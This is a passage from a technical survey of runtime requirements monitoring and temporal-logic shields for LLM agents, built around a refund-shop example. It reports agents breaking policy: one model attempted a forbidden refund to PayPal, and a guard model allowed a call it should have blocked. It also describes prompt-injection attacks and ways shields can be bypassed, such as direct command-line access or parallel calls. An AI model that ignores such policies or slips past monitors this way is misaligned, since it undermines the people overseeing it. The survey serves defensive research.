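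Translating requirements into formulas needs care. Souza and colleagues want "dispatch ambulance" to fail at most once a week, but their formula for a maximum number of failures requires the count to stay *below* the limit, so a limit of one allows no failures. Their formula for success rates has a milder version of the same problem, because a rate of exactly 95% does not satisfy it.

Awareness requirements can also refer to each other. For example, one requires the weekly 95% target for database searches to be met in 75% of cases over a month. Missing the target in one week might call for a small correction, while missing it repeatedly would justify a deeper analysis of the database. To avoid circular references, Souza and colleagues arrange requirements in levels, and each awareness requirement can refer only to requirements one level below it.

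These higher levels can also control how the system responds. If ambulances miss their daily targets, the dispatch system sends a message to all its users. A second awareness requirement then lowers the targets by ten percentage points, to 50% and 70%, so that another message goes out only if performance gets worse. Weakening the requirement this way does not make ambulances arrive sooner, and anyone who sees the verdict "satisfied" the next day needs to know that the targets have changed.

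Souza and colleagues tested their monitoring tool, EEAT, on scenarios for the common patterns, with versions that should come out true, false or indeterminate. EEAT gave the right verdict in every case, including further scenarios for the ambulance system's own requirements. This is good evidence that software can evaluate awareness requirements during a run. The experiments did not examine whether having these requirements would help dispatchers run a better ambulance service. In a separate test on general temporal patterns, EEAT processed 137 pairs of events per second, far more than a shop with forty open returns would need.

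### Goal trees that record what happened

To calculate a success rate, a monitor has to distinguish one attempt at a goal from the next, but an ordinary goal tree contains each goal only once. *Runtime Goal Models* (Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues) illustrates the problem with a cash machine. In its tree, starting the machine includes putting in cash, but an operator can skip this step if enough money is left from the day before. The tree also has a single goal for a customer session, although the machine may serve many customers between start-up and shutdown.

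Dalpiaz and colleagues conclude that a tree drawn at design time lacks information that a monitor needs. It doesn't specify the order of the tasks or how often each may occur, and it has no place to record whether a particular attempt is running, waiting, succeeded or failed. They add the order and the repetitions by annotating each goal with an expression for the permitted sequences of its parts:

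| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A ; B | A, then B |
| A # B | both, with their events interleaved in any way |
| A \| B | either A or B |
| opt(A) | A may be left out |
| A⁺ | A once or several times in sequence |
| A^# | A once or several times, possibly overlapping |
| try(A) ? B : C | B if A succeeds, C if A fails |

The main example is a meeting scheduler. The goal of scheduling a meeting is annotated "collect timetables ; (choose schedule # choose location)", which means that the system must collect timetables first and can then choose the schedule and location concurrently. To collect timetables, the system either retrieves online calendars or emails the participants, and calls them if emailing fails. This is written "(try(email) ? skip : call) | retrieve calendars", where "skip" means doing nothing. Emailing is itself annotated "(send mail ; opt(process response))^#", with "^#"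 because there are several participants and "opt" because some may never reply.

The monitor records the states in a second tree, which it builds during the run. Each node represents one attempt at a goal or task. When a task starts, the monitor adds a node for it and for any goals above it that don't yet have one. Whenever a node's state changes, the monitor updates the goal above it by comparing the events so far with the annotation. A goal succeeds when the events form a complete permitted sequence, and fails when they can no longer become one.

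One of their traces begins with two emails, of which one fails, and continues with a phone call.

| Event | Email participants | Collect timetables | Schedule meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First email starts | running | running | running |
| Second email starts | running | running | running |
| Second email fails | failed | running | running |
| Phone call starts | failed | running | running |
| Phone call succeeds | failed | succeeded | running |

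When the email fails, the emailing goal ends because its annotation does not allow for failure. The goal above it continues because its annotation allows for a phone call instead. After the call succeeds, the goal of scheduling the meeting is still unfinished because the system has not yet chosen a time or place.

The second tree also helps keep cases separate. For example, an analyst can require the system to retrieve calendars before it books a convention centre. The monitor applies this constraint to each meeting separately, so calendars retrieved for Monday's meeting do not permit a booking for Friday's. The shop needs the same separation between orders.

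It is sometimes unclear which attempt an event belongs to. If the system is organising two meetings and starts an email, the monitor has to work out which meeting the email is for. Dalpiaz and colleagues assume that a method for doing this exists. In the shop, an order number in every tool call would be enough. Dalpiaz and colleagues illustrate their algorithms on scenarios and have implemented only one component, a Prolog program that checks whether a trace matches an annotation, so there are no performance figures to compare with those of Wang and colleagues.

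The states in the tree are also only as reliable as the tasks' reports. In the trace above, the first email was still running when "collect timetables" succeeded, and the tree would look the same if the phone call had produced no timetable. Wang and colleagues' method is stricter here because it checks the effect of each monitored task separately. For refunds, it would check for a payment in the bank's records, regardless of what the payment service returned to the agent.

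Annotations can nevertheless expose a fault that the shop's five formulas miss. Suppose each order has the annotation "approval ; refund call ; confirmation message", and the agent issues the refund twice before it writes to the customer. The second refund call does not fit the sequence, so the monitor marks the order as failed. If the agent instead repeats the refund after sending the confirmation, the order stays "succeeded", because the algorithm does not change a goal's state once the goal has succeeded or failed.

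## Measuring how often goals are met: monitored obstacles and satisfaction rates

No shop can be sure that every refund will arrive within 72 hours, because some customers close their accounts and some banks have outages. A more realistic goal is that the refund arrives on time for at least 95% of valid requests, which a single late refund doesn't violate.

Requirements engineers call a goal that must be met at a required rate a probabilistic goal. The rate may come from a regulation, an industry standard or common practice. *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) uses such goals to assess risks at design time, when analysts have to ask experts how often each obstacle occurs.

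Experts' estimates of how often obstacles occur may be wrong. For his doctoral thesis, *Software Requirements Engineering*, Cailliau (2018) asked five experienced ambulance workers in Brussels how often various things go wrong on a call. One estimated that the crew's data terminal was switched off in most likely 67% of cases, while the other four put it at 0% or 1%. The recorded figure was 33.3%.

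In 2017 Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore proposed measuring the rates while the system runs. Their software monitors the leaf obstacles, the most concrete ones at the bottom of the obstacle tree, and uses them to calculate how often the high-level goals are met. If a goal's rate falls below the required rate, the software switches to different countermeasures.

### Counting verdicts

The method calculates a formula's state probability for each state of the system, such as "refund call just made". This is the share of possible continuations from that state that satisfy the formula. A goal has to hold from every state, so its satisfaction rate is the lowest of its state probabilities. An obstacle's rate is the highest of its state probabilities, because one bad state is enough to cause a problem. For example, an obstacle with state probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a rate of 0.9.

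This is stricter than the success rates of Souza and colleagues, which pool all cases. Suppose 4 of the shop's 380 refund calls on ordinary days lead to late payments, as do 12 of its 20 calls on the eve of a public holiday. The pooled rate of late payments is 16 in 400, or 4%, but the rate in the worst state is 60%. The monitor distinguishes states by their predicates, so it can detect this only if "holiday eve" is one of them.

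The paper's main example is a flood warning system that measures a river's depth by radar. One obstacle is a dusty environment, defined as dust that is present now and for the next two seconds. Before the system starts, the tool builds one monitor for this formula with the three-valued method of Bauer and colleagues. While the system runs, the tool observes it once a second and each time starts a new copy of the monitor to check whether the obstacle occurs from that moment on.

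In the example, the system passes through three states. There is dust in states A and B, but not in C.

| Observation | State | Did the obstacle occur from here? | Verdict reached at observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | yes | 2 |
| 1 | B | no | 3 |
| 2 | B | no | 3 |
| 3 | C | no | 3 |
| 4 | C | no | 4 |
| 5 | A | no | 7 |
| 6 | A | no | 7 |
| 7 | C | no | 7 |

By observation 7, the obstacle has occurred in one of three cases from state A, none of two from B, and none of three from C. Its measured rate is the highest of these, one third. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde give 50% because they treat the copy started at observation 6 as still undecided. But the air is clear at observation 7, so that copy already has its verdict, just as the copy started at observation 2 had its verdict at observation 3.

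Building a new monitor every second would be too slow, so each copy stores only its current position in the shared monitor. Once a copy reaches a verdict, the tool updates a counter and deletes the copy.

Undecided copies don't count towards the rate, which can distort it. In the shop, an on-time transfer produces a verdict as soon as the money arrives, perhaps after a day, while a late one stays undecided for the full 48 hours. If the bank slows down on Monday, the figures on Tuesday evening will include Monday's fastest transfers but none of the late ones.

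The obstacle also needs a time limit. Without one, a monitor could never confirm it from an unfinished run, and the measured rate would stay at 0% however unreliable the bank was.

### From obstacles to goals

Dust is one of two obstacles to accurate depth readings in the flood system. The other is false echoes, and either is enough to make the goal fail. Suppose dust has a rate of 5% and false echoes have a rate of 2%. The tool arranges the obstacles in a decision diagram and works through it:

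1. In 5% of cases there is dust, and the goal fails whether or not there is a false echo.
2. In the other 95% the goal fails only if there is a false echo, which adds 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019.
3. The total is 0.05 + 0.019 = 0.069, so the goal holds in 93.1% of cases.

The paper then states that the system has to adapt if the required rate is 92%. This appears to be a slip, because 93.1% is above 92%. Elsewhere in the paper, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde correctly state that the system should adapt when the measured rate falls below the required one. A required rate of 95% would call for adaptation here.

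Many moderate obstacles can together make a goal's satisfaction rate very low. Cailliau, who had volunteered on Brussels ambulances, estimated the rates of 34 leaf obstacles from his own experience, including a printer running out of paper. Without countermeasures, the goal of resolving every incident had an estimated satisfaction rate of 6.2%, far below the required 95%. Seventeen of the obstacles were each enough to bring the rate below 95%.

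The multiplication in step 2 assumes that the obstacles are independent, meaning that false echoes are as common in clear air as in dust. The goal would hold in 95% of cases if false echoes occurred only in dust, and in 93% if they occurred only in clear air. The error is small here because either obstacle alone causes failure.

Assuming that failures are independent can lead to a large underestimate of the failure rate when a goal fails only if two things go wrong together. Suppose a shop pays by card whenever a bank transfer fails, and that transfers fail in 5% of cases and card payments in 2%. If the failures are independent, both methods fail in 0.1% of cases. If both rely on the same payment service, every card failure might coincide with a failed transfer, and both would fail in 2% of cases, which is 20 times as often. A shop that relies on a backup should therefore count joint failures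 directly.

### Choosing countermeasures by cost

Analysts list possible countermeasures at design time and assign each a cost. When a goal's satisfaction rate falls below the required level, the tool searches for the lowest-cost combination that would raise it to that level. If several combinations tie on cost, it picks the one with the highest satisfaction rate. It never combines countermeasures that conflict.

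For the flood system, the top goal is to warn local people of imminent danger. Its satisfaction rate was 52% without countermeasures, below the required 80%. Of the 64 possible combinations of six countermeasures, eight met the requirement. The best one used two countermeasures at a total cost of 2 and reached 81%. Another used four at a cost of 4 and reached only 77%, so adding countermeasures doesn't always help.

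The tool tries every combination of countermeasures, so each additional countermeasure doubles the number it has to try. If no combination reaches the required rate, the system can use the one that comes closest or ask a person to define new countermeasures.

Each countermeasure has separate procedures for switching it on and off. In one simulated run of the flood system, the ultrasound sensor that measured the river's speed began to fail more often at 08:26. The top goal's satisfaction rate fell below the required level, so the tool switched to a camera. At 09:21 the tool switched back to ultrasound because the camera's images had become too noisy.

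### The ambulance simulation

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested the method on a larger system, which dispatches ambulances in Brussels. Their model had 44 goals and 158 leaf obstacles, and the tool built all the monitors in about 10 seconds. During the simulation, it read 351 predicates every second and compared the goals' satisfaction rates with the required rates every five minutes. The simulation had 15 ambulances and reached 100 incidents in four hours, while the real service has about 25 ambulances and handles about 250 incidents a day.

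They ran three scenarios:

- **Rush hour.** More ambulances got stuck in traffic. The tool activated a component that sends another ambulance when the first is stuck, and it also relaxed a goal to allow more time for the drive to hospital.
- **Day and night.** At night, the goal of not sending out ambulances that are already on the road had a required rate of 50%. During the day it was 80%, because crews prefer to return to their station between incidents. The tool switched to a component that first assigns ambulances waiting at a station.
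- **Forgotten buttons.** Late at night and early in the morning, crews often forgot to report their status by pressing a button. The tool switched to automatic status detection.

In all three cases, the rate rose back above the required level. In the rush-hour scenario, some of the improvement may come from relaxing the goal.

The simulation shows that software can track this many obstacles at once and switch countermeasures without a person's help. It is weaker evidence that the method would improve a real ambulance service, because the researchers wrote the dispatch software and the simulator themselves, chose the countermeasures, and did not compare the results with those of a human dispatcher. The size of the model is also uncertain, since Cailliau gives different figures for what appears to be the same simulation (56 goals, 54 leaf obstacles and 109 monitors).

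Speed could also be a problem. The search for countermeasures took about two minutes. Because simulated time ran ten times as fast as real time, about 20 minutes passed for the simulated ambulances before the tool could respond. In real use the delay would be two minutes, which is short compared with a rush hour. The rates were also useful in practice, because surprising ones led the researchers to faulty specifications, such as unrealistic time limits.

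### How many observations are enough

Early rates are unreliable. In the dust example, the measured rate was 100% from observations 2 to 6 because only one copy from state A had reached a verdict. With two occurrences in four observations, the rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 99%.

Cailliau uses a standard formula for the number of observations needed. For an estimated rate *p* and a margin of error *m* with 95% confidence, it is:

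n = (1.96 / m)² × p × (1 − p)

For a rate of 20% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 6,146 observations, which take 1 hour and 42 minutes at one per second. The system has to be in the state that determines the rate for all of that time, so the wait is much longer if the state is rare.

The formula also assumes that the observations are independent. If there is dust in the air now, there will probably be dust a second later, so 6,146 consecutive seconds contain less information than 6,146 independent observations. Separate transfers are a better unit for the shop to count. To measure a late-payment rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, the shop would need about 750 transfers, which takes almost two months at 400 a month.

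A long record makes the rate more precise but slower to change. Ten new occurrences in a row raise a rate of 5 in 10 from 50% to 75%, but they raise a rate of 5 in 1,000 only from 0.5% to about 1.5%. Cailliau therefore suggests that the tool can discard old observations and keep, for example, only the last 100. At a rate of 20%, this widens the margin of error to about eight percentage points, so a shop that kept only its last 100 transfers would notice a sudden change at the bank but not a gradual one.

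This noise may cause a system to switch countermeasures unnecessarily. In the flood simulation, an inaccurate measurement pushed the top goal below its required rate for two seconds, but the drop was too short to trigger an adaptation.

Expert estimates can help while there is little data. Cailliau starts from the experts' probability distribution for an obstacle and updates it with the observed counts using Bayes' theorem. The result depends mostly on the experts at first, then increasingly on the data. This works well if the experts are roughly right. If they are wrong, like the four who thought the terminals were almost never off, the estimate takes longer to correct.

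### Obstacles nobody listed

The tool calculates a goal's rate from the obstacles in the tree, so an obstacle missing from the tree doesn't lower the rate. If the shop lists closed accounts and bank holidays but not refunds in the wrong currency, the calculated rate could stay at 97% even if many more customers didn't get their money. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde leave such "unknown unknowns" to future work and suggest that machine learning might identify new obstacles during the run.

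A simpler way for the shop to check whether something is missing is to measure directly how many customers get their money within 72 hours, the parent goal's deadline. If the measured rate is 90% and the tree gives 97%, either the tree is incomplete or one of its rates is wrong, though the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

### Goals that hold to a degree

A satisfaction rate counts a refund that arrives after 73 hours as one failure, the same as a refund that arrives after three weeks. Fuzzy logic can distinguish them because it gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For example, "roughly two" might be fully true of 2.0, half true of 1.75, and false of anything below 1.5 or above 2.5.

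Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, in *RELAX*, use this logic in a language for requirements that a system may relax under difficult conditions. In one example, an office must synchronise Alice's devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes afterwards. The relaxed version requires this "as early as possible" after she arrives and "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes. Whittle and colleagues argue that probability alone is not enough, because it can express how likely the system is to meet a time limit but not uncertainty about what the limit should be.

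*Fuzzy goals for requirements-driven adaptation* (Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2010) also uses fuzzy logic to represent partly satisfied goals, and it adds goals that trigger an adaptation when they are violated. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde prefer probabilities because they can be defined precisely in terms of states and behaviours that a monitor can observe. A satisfaction rate of 93% means the goal held in 93 of 100 cases, whereas a fuzzy truth value of 0.93 depends on a curve drawn by an analyst.

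RELAX is also more flexible in that analysts don't have to list the possible adaptations in advance. The system may respond in any way that satisfies the relaxed requirements, whereas the ambulance system could only choose from a prepared list. But Whittle and colleagues applied RELAX only to a written description of a smart home, so their study shows how to write such requirements but doesn't test how well a running system would follow them.

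A monitor also needs a cut-off to act on relaxed requirements. The truth value of "as early as possible" falls with every hour of delay but never reaches zero, so a refund that arrives after three years still satisfies it to a tiny degree.

Some requirements should never be relaxed. Whittle and colleagues call these invariants and give safety properties as an example. The shop's rule against refunds before approval should be an invariant too, because with a required rate of 98%, the agent could make eight unapproved refunds in 400 without triggering any adaptation.

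## The case for temporal-logic shields on an agent's tool calls

A rule such as "no refund call before approval" has to hold for every order, so measuring how often an agent breaks it is not enough. A shield checks each tool call before it goes out, using software that runs outside the language model. Shield developers argue that the check therefore doesn't depend on the model's instructions, its reasoning or a customer's attempts to persuade it.

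A shop could instead put the rule in the model's instructions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this failed. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tried to send the money to PayPal. Agents built on leading commercial models of 2025 averaged 80.56% for following such policies. Newer models may score higher, but an instruction cannot guarantee that a model will follow it.

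A second language model could check the first, but it can make mistakes too. In another of their tests, an agent tried to look up a customer's order before verifying her identity. A guard model called DynaGuard allowed the call, even though it had the policy in plain English.

Instructions also work less well with weaker models. Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. With the procedure in its prompt, an agent avoided the forbidden action in 94% of the tasks that contained one, but in only 45% when it used a smaller model. Their shield prevented the forbidden action in 98% of these tasks with either model.

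### Shields for circuits and learning agents

Shields come from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits that are too complex to verify, or that come from a supplier who does not disclose the source code. They attach a small extra circuit that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output when it would violate a property, so nobody has to analyse the design itself.

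Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The shield enforces three rules:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

A circuit that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules but stop all traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore require *minimum interference* as well as correctness. The shield may change an output only when necessary, and as little as possible, so that the design keeps useful behaviour the rules don't mention, such as adjusting the lights to the traffic.

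An earlier method by Fred Schneider halts a program when it is about to break a rule. A traffic light must always show something, so its shield has to supply a correct output immediately. A refund agent is easier to shield, because the shop can usually hold back a call while the agent tries something else.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns from the rewards. Without a shield, the agent would also try dangerous actions. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice and replace it with a safe action if it is unsafe. Shields for language-model agents mostly check the call after the model chooses it, but they usually reject an unsafe call and send the model an explanation instead of replacing it.

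### The safety game and its winning region

A shield that blocks only actions that immediately break a rule can intervene too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. To find the last safe moment to intervene, they treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. In each round the environment makes a move, such as a change in the road, and the system responds with an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

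The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. Software can compute it by elimination:

1. Start with W₀, the set of all safe states.
2. Form Wₖ₊₁ by keeping only those states in Wₖ where, for every move of the environment, the system has an action that leads to a state in Wₖ.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out. The remaining set W is the winning region.

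The shield then permits an action exactly when the action leads to a state in W. This also minimizes interference, because the shield forbids an action only if the environment could afterwards force a violation.

A hot-water tank shows how a shield differs from a simple check. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the controller must wait at least three seconds between valve changes. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but 6 more litres may flow in before the controller can close it. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since 3 litres may flow out during the three seconds after closing.

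These limits depend on a model of the environment. The model Alshiekh and colleagues use can be coarse, but it has to include everything the environment might do. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room.

The game can also become very large. The tank's game has only 602 states, but *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) shows how fast the number can grow for a related type of shield. The time to solve a safety game is linear in the size of its graph, but that size can be exponential in the number of states needed to express the rules. The paper's formula gives an upper bound of 41,160 game states for rules with 10 states, and almost 84 million for rules with 20.

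Most shields for language-model agents test only whether the next call breaks a rule, given the trace so far, and do not solve such a game. This test is enough for a plain prohibition, such as a ban on refunds. The agent can always refrain from issuing a refund, so it has a safe move in every state where it has not yet broken the rule.

The simpler test can fail when a rule also requires an action. Suppose the shop adds a rule that if an agent promises a refund, it must issue the refund before the session ends. The agent emails a promise before it has approval, which breaks neither rule. Then the supervisor rejects the return, and the agent has to break one of the rules. A shield based on the winning region would have blocked the promise, because the supervisor is part of the environment and may reject the return.

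### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that constrain agents. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates, and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son, though the user may know other people called Bob.

1. The trigger is that the agent is about to make a transfer.
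2. The predicate is that the recipient is not a verified family member.
3. If the predicate is true, the enforcement pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm.

AgentSpec connects to the agent's loop before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes. A rule can ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or make the language model examine its own plan. The last option returns the decision to a model, so a rule that uses it loses the main advantage of a shield.

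The language has no temporal operators. To forbid refunds before approval, the shop would set the refund call as the trigger and write a Python function that searches the trace for an approval of the same order. The rule would work, but its temporal part would be ordinary program code rather than a formula that a logic tool could analyse.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs code. It received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as reading sensitive files, and prepared a program to run in 422 cases. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports a success rate of over 90%, which fits the data if one leaves out two categories where the agent had written code without the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 programs they missed, 22 were in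 the side-channel vulnerability category.

The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 of them as harmless, including all 24 in the category "unsafe deserialization". About one alarm in six was therefore false. The rules and the inspection together stopped the other 275 programs.

The second agent controls a robot in a household. Without rules, it completed 78.57% of the tasks that risked breaking or dropping something and 28.57% of those with a fire hazard. With rules, it completed none of the hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything that must not get wet, covered 96 of 250 hazardous scenarios.

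The third is a self-driving system. It obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck. The rules it was given came from an earlier project on repairing its behaviour in such scenarios, so this result mainly shows that AgentSpec can express and enforce them.

The researchers also wrote the code agent's rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. This is good evidence that rules stop dangers that somebody has described, but not that they stop new ones. A further experiment, in which OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, is more informative about that:

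| Agent | Result with rules written by o1 |
|---|---|
| Code | stopped 87.26% of risky programs |
| Household robot | precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% |
| Self-driving car | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

Precision is the share of blocked tasks that were hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous tasks that the rules blocked. The paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, but by the usual definitions that share is the recall, so the rules missed nearly three in ten hazardous tasks. They did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another rule banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

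Speed is not an obstacle, since evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds and the agents' runs lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

### Agent-C: a solver query during generation

Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, has ordering rules built into its language. *Before* requires an earlier call whenever a certain call occurs, and *After* requires a later one. The shop's rule becomes a single formula about all orders:

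∀t (refund call at t → ∃t′ < t: approval at t′ for the same order)

The shop therefore doesn't need a separate copy for each of its forty open returns. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to stored data, such as an order's original payment method.

Agent-C checks a call while the model is still producing it:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any stored data that the rules mention.
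3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into first-order logic.
4. It passes the result to Z3, an SMT solver, which resembles a SAT solver but can also handle numbers and text.
5. If the solver finds a way to continue the trace that satisfies the rules, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

With open-weight models, Agent-C has access to the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it can regenerate a call from its start. Commercial providers do not give out all these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Only the version for open-weight models relies on token-level control, so Xiao and colleagues' objection to that reliance does not apply to the version for commercial models. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message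 for the model to read before its next call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a new call, the extended trace also complies. A trace complies if at least one continuation of it satisfies the rules. They reject a stricter test that would require every continuation to satisfy the rules, because an agent could nearly always break a rule later.

This looks further ahead than testing only the next call, but it assumes that the environment will respond favorably. In the example of the premature promise, the solver would find a continuation in which the supervisor approves the return, so the email would go out. If the supervisor then refused, the refund rule would block the payment and Agent-C could end the session only with an error.

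The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the stored data during the check. If a supervisor withdraws approval for a refund between the check and the payment, the shop could still pay it.

In the tests, agents with Agent-C followed the policies 100% of the time, and in almost all cases they also completed more tasks. The open-weight models' compliance averaged 37.79% with no safeguard, 73.8% with DynaGuard and 82.27% with AgentSpec. Agent-C's developers wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and an AgentSpec expert might have achieved a higher rate.

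### ContrAgent: contracts with the environment

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, divides each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. This division resembles the one between domain assumptions and subgoals, although a contract need not serve a parent goal.

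The predicates fall into two groups. Tool calls, their arguments and their number depend on the agent. Tool results, user messages and permissions depend on the environment, and an assumption may use only predicates from this second group. During the run, each contract has one of three values:

- IDLE: the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- FAIL: the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not.
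- ACTIVE: neither has happened, although the agent may still have something left to do.

Suppose the policy service returns a record without an authorised amount, and the agent refunds too much. A monitor that checks only the guarantee would attribute the error to the agent. ContrAgent reports that the assumption about the service failed, so the shop knows what to repair. ContrAgent can also withhold a faulty result from the model, but it cannot undo anything the tool has already done.

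A language model helps write the contracts by translating policy documents into formulas over a fixed set of predicates. The system translates each formula back into plain language for a person to review. The checks during the run use no model.

This independence also helps against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 language models. Their contracts treated any name or address that came from a tool result rather than the user as untrusted, and blocked calls that would send something to an untrusted target unless it was one of the task's legitimate targets. Overall, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%.

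Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others made it put the attacker's text in its reply. A shield on tool calls cannot stop either kind. The contracts also relied on the benchmark's reference solutions to identify legitimate targets, and a real shop has no such solutions. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent test would be valuable.

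### One rule through one run

ContrAgent checks each event by *formula progression*. Instead of rereading the trace, the monitor stores what remains of the formula and rewrites it after every event. For a formula of the form "P unless N", there are three cases:

- If N holds at this event, the remaining formula is *true*.
- If N does not hold but P does, the formula stays the same.
- If neither holds, the remaining formula is *false*.

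For the shop's rule, P is "not refund call" and N is "approval". The following run concerns one order.

| Event | Refund call? | Approval? | Remaining formula | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | – | – | (not refund call) W approval | – |
| Agent looks up the order | no | no | (not refund call) W approval | allow |
| Agent proposes a refund | yes | no | *false* | block and restore the previous formula |
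| Agent requests approval and gets it | no | yes | *true* | allow |
| Agent proposes the refund again | yes | no | *true* | allow |
| Agent proposes a second refund | yes | no | *true* | allow |

The last row is the duplicate refund that none of the shop's five formulas forbids. To stop it, the shop would need another contract, such as one that allows at most one refund call per order.

Without the restoration in the third row, the formula would stay *false* and the shield would block every later refund for the order, even after approval. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, attributes this problem to confusing an attempt with its effect. The agent attempted an unapproved refund, and an audit should record that, but no money left the shop. A shield should therefore evaluate a new call against the effects that have occurred. Ferrando also warns against resetting the whole monitor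 after each rejection, because that could erase the record of an approval the agent had already obtained.

When a rule requires an action, the remaining formula also shows what the agent still has to do. If every refund requires a confirmation email, the remaining formula after a refund includes "eventually confirmation". At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything still pending. If a contract requires a certain tool as the next action, ContrAgent tells the agent as soon as the trigger occurs and rejects every other call. In both cases, the model still has to carry out the missing action.

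Progression takes no longer per event on a long trace than on a short one, because the monitor never goes back to earlier events. But it can detect a violation late. Suppose a contract requires a confirmation email after every refund and forbids all emails once the customer has unsubscribed. If the agent issues a refund and the customer unsubscribes before the email goes out, the contract becomes impossible to fulfil. The remaining formula combines "eventually an email" with "always no email", but simplification does not expose the contradiction because neither half is *false* by itself. ContrAgent reports the failure only when the agent tries to send the email or the session ends. The state machines of Bauer and colleagues would report it as soon as the customer unsubscribed, but software has to build them in full first.

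### More than one kind of monitor

Some rules are about the order of events and others about the content of a message. Ferrando argues that one monitoring method should not have to cover both, and built AgenticRV to combine several. It converts events from different agent frameworks into a common format and gives each monitor only the fields it needs. It then translates the monitors' verdicts into common terms such as "permit" and "reject". In his experiments, a single rejection blocks a call. Like the systems above, AgenticRV does not derive its checks from a model of the environment.

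The main example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor requires a recent approval and a recent backup point before the agent makes repairs. It also blocks reports that another program has marked as secret, without receiving their text. A second monitor, an ordinary program, checks each outgoing report's destination against a list and searches its text for a secret key.

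Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 tool decisions, of which 6 were unsafe. No language model took part.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal only | 2 | 0 |
| Report check only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report with the wrong mark. The report check missed two repairs, one without approval and one whose approval was too old.

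Ferrando constructed the cases to give each monitor a gap, so the figures show that the monitors can complement each other but not how often a real agent would need both. The figures also support checking the report's text more strongly than they support using different formalisms, because ContrAgent's predicates can compare text with a pattern. A single temporal formula could therefore cover the destination, the secret key and the approval. Separate monitors still keep the confidential text from the temporal one, and each can catch some of the other's mistakes.

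A second experiment examined what information a monitor needs. A monitor can be exact only if any two traces it cannot distinguish require the same verdict. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, an approval for one incident allowed a report about another. When he hid the events that recorded approvals, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports. The shop would have the same problems if its monitor did not receive the order numbers or the supervisor's decisions.

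Ferrando also proves that a shield prevents every forbidden effect if four conditions hold:

- Every effect passes through a checkpoint that can hold it back.
- Checks and effects take place one at a time, so each check takes account of all completed effects.
- A mandatory check rejects every call that would break the rule, and the call waits for its verdict.
- A rejection, or a failure of the check itself, actually stops the call.

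An agent with access to a command line might break the first condition by contacting the payment service directly. The second condition can fail when an agent makes several calls in parallel. If the shop allows one refund per order and the agent proposes two for the same order at once, both checks may run before either refund is recorded, so both calls go through.

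## The case for judging goal completion with models instead of formulas

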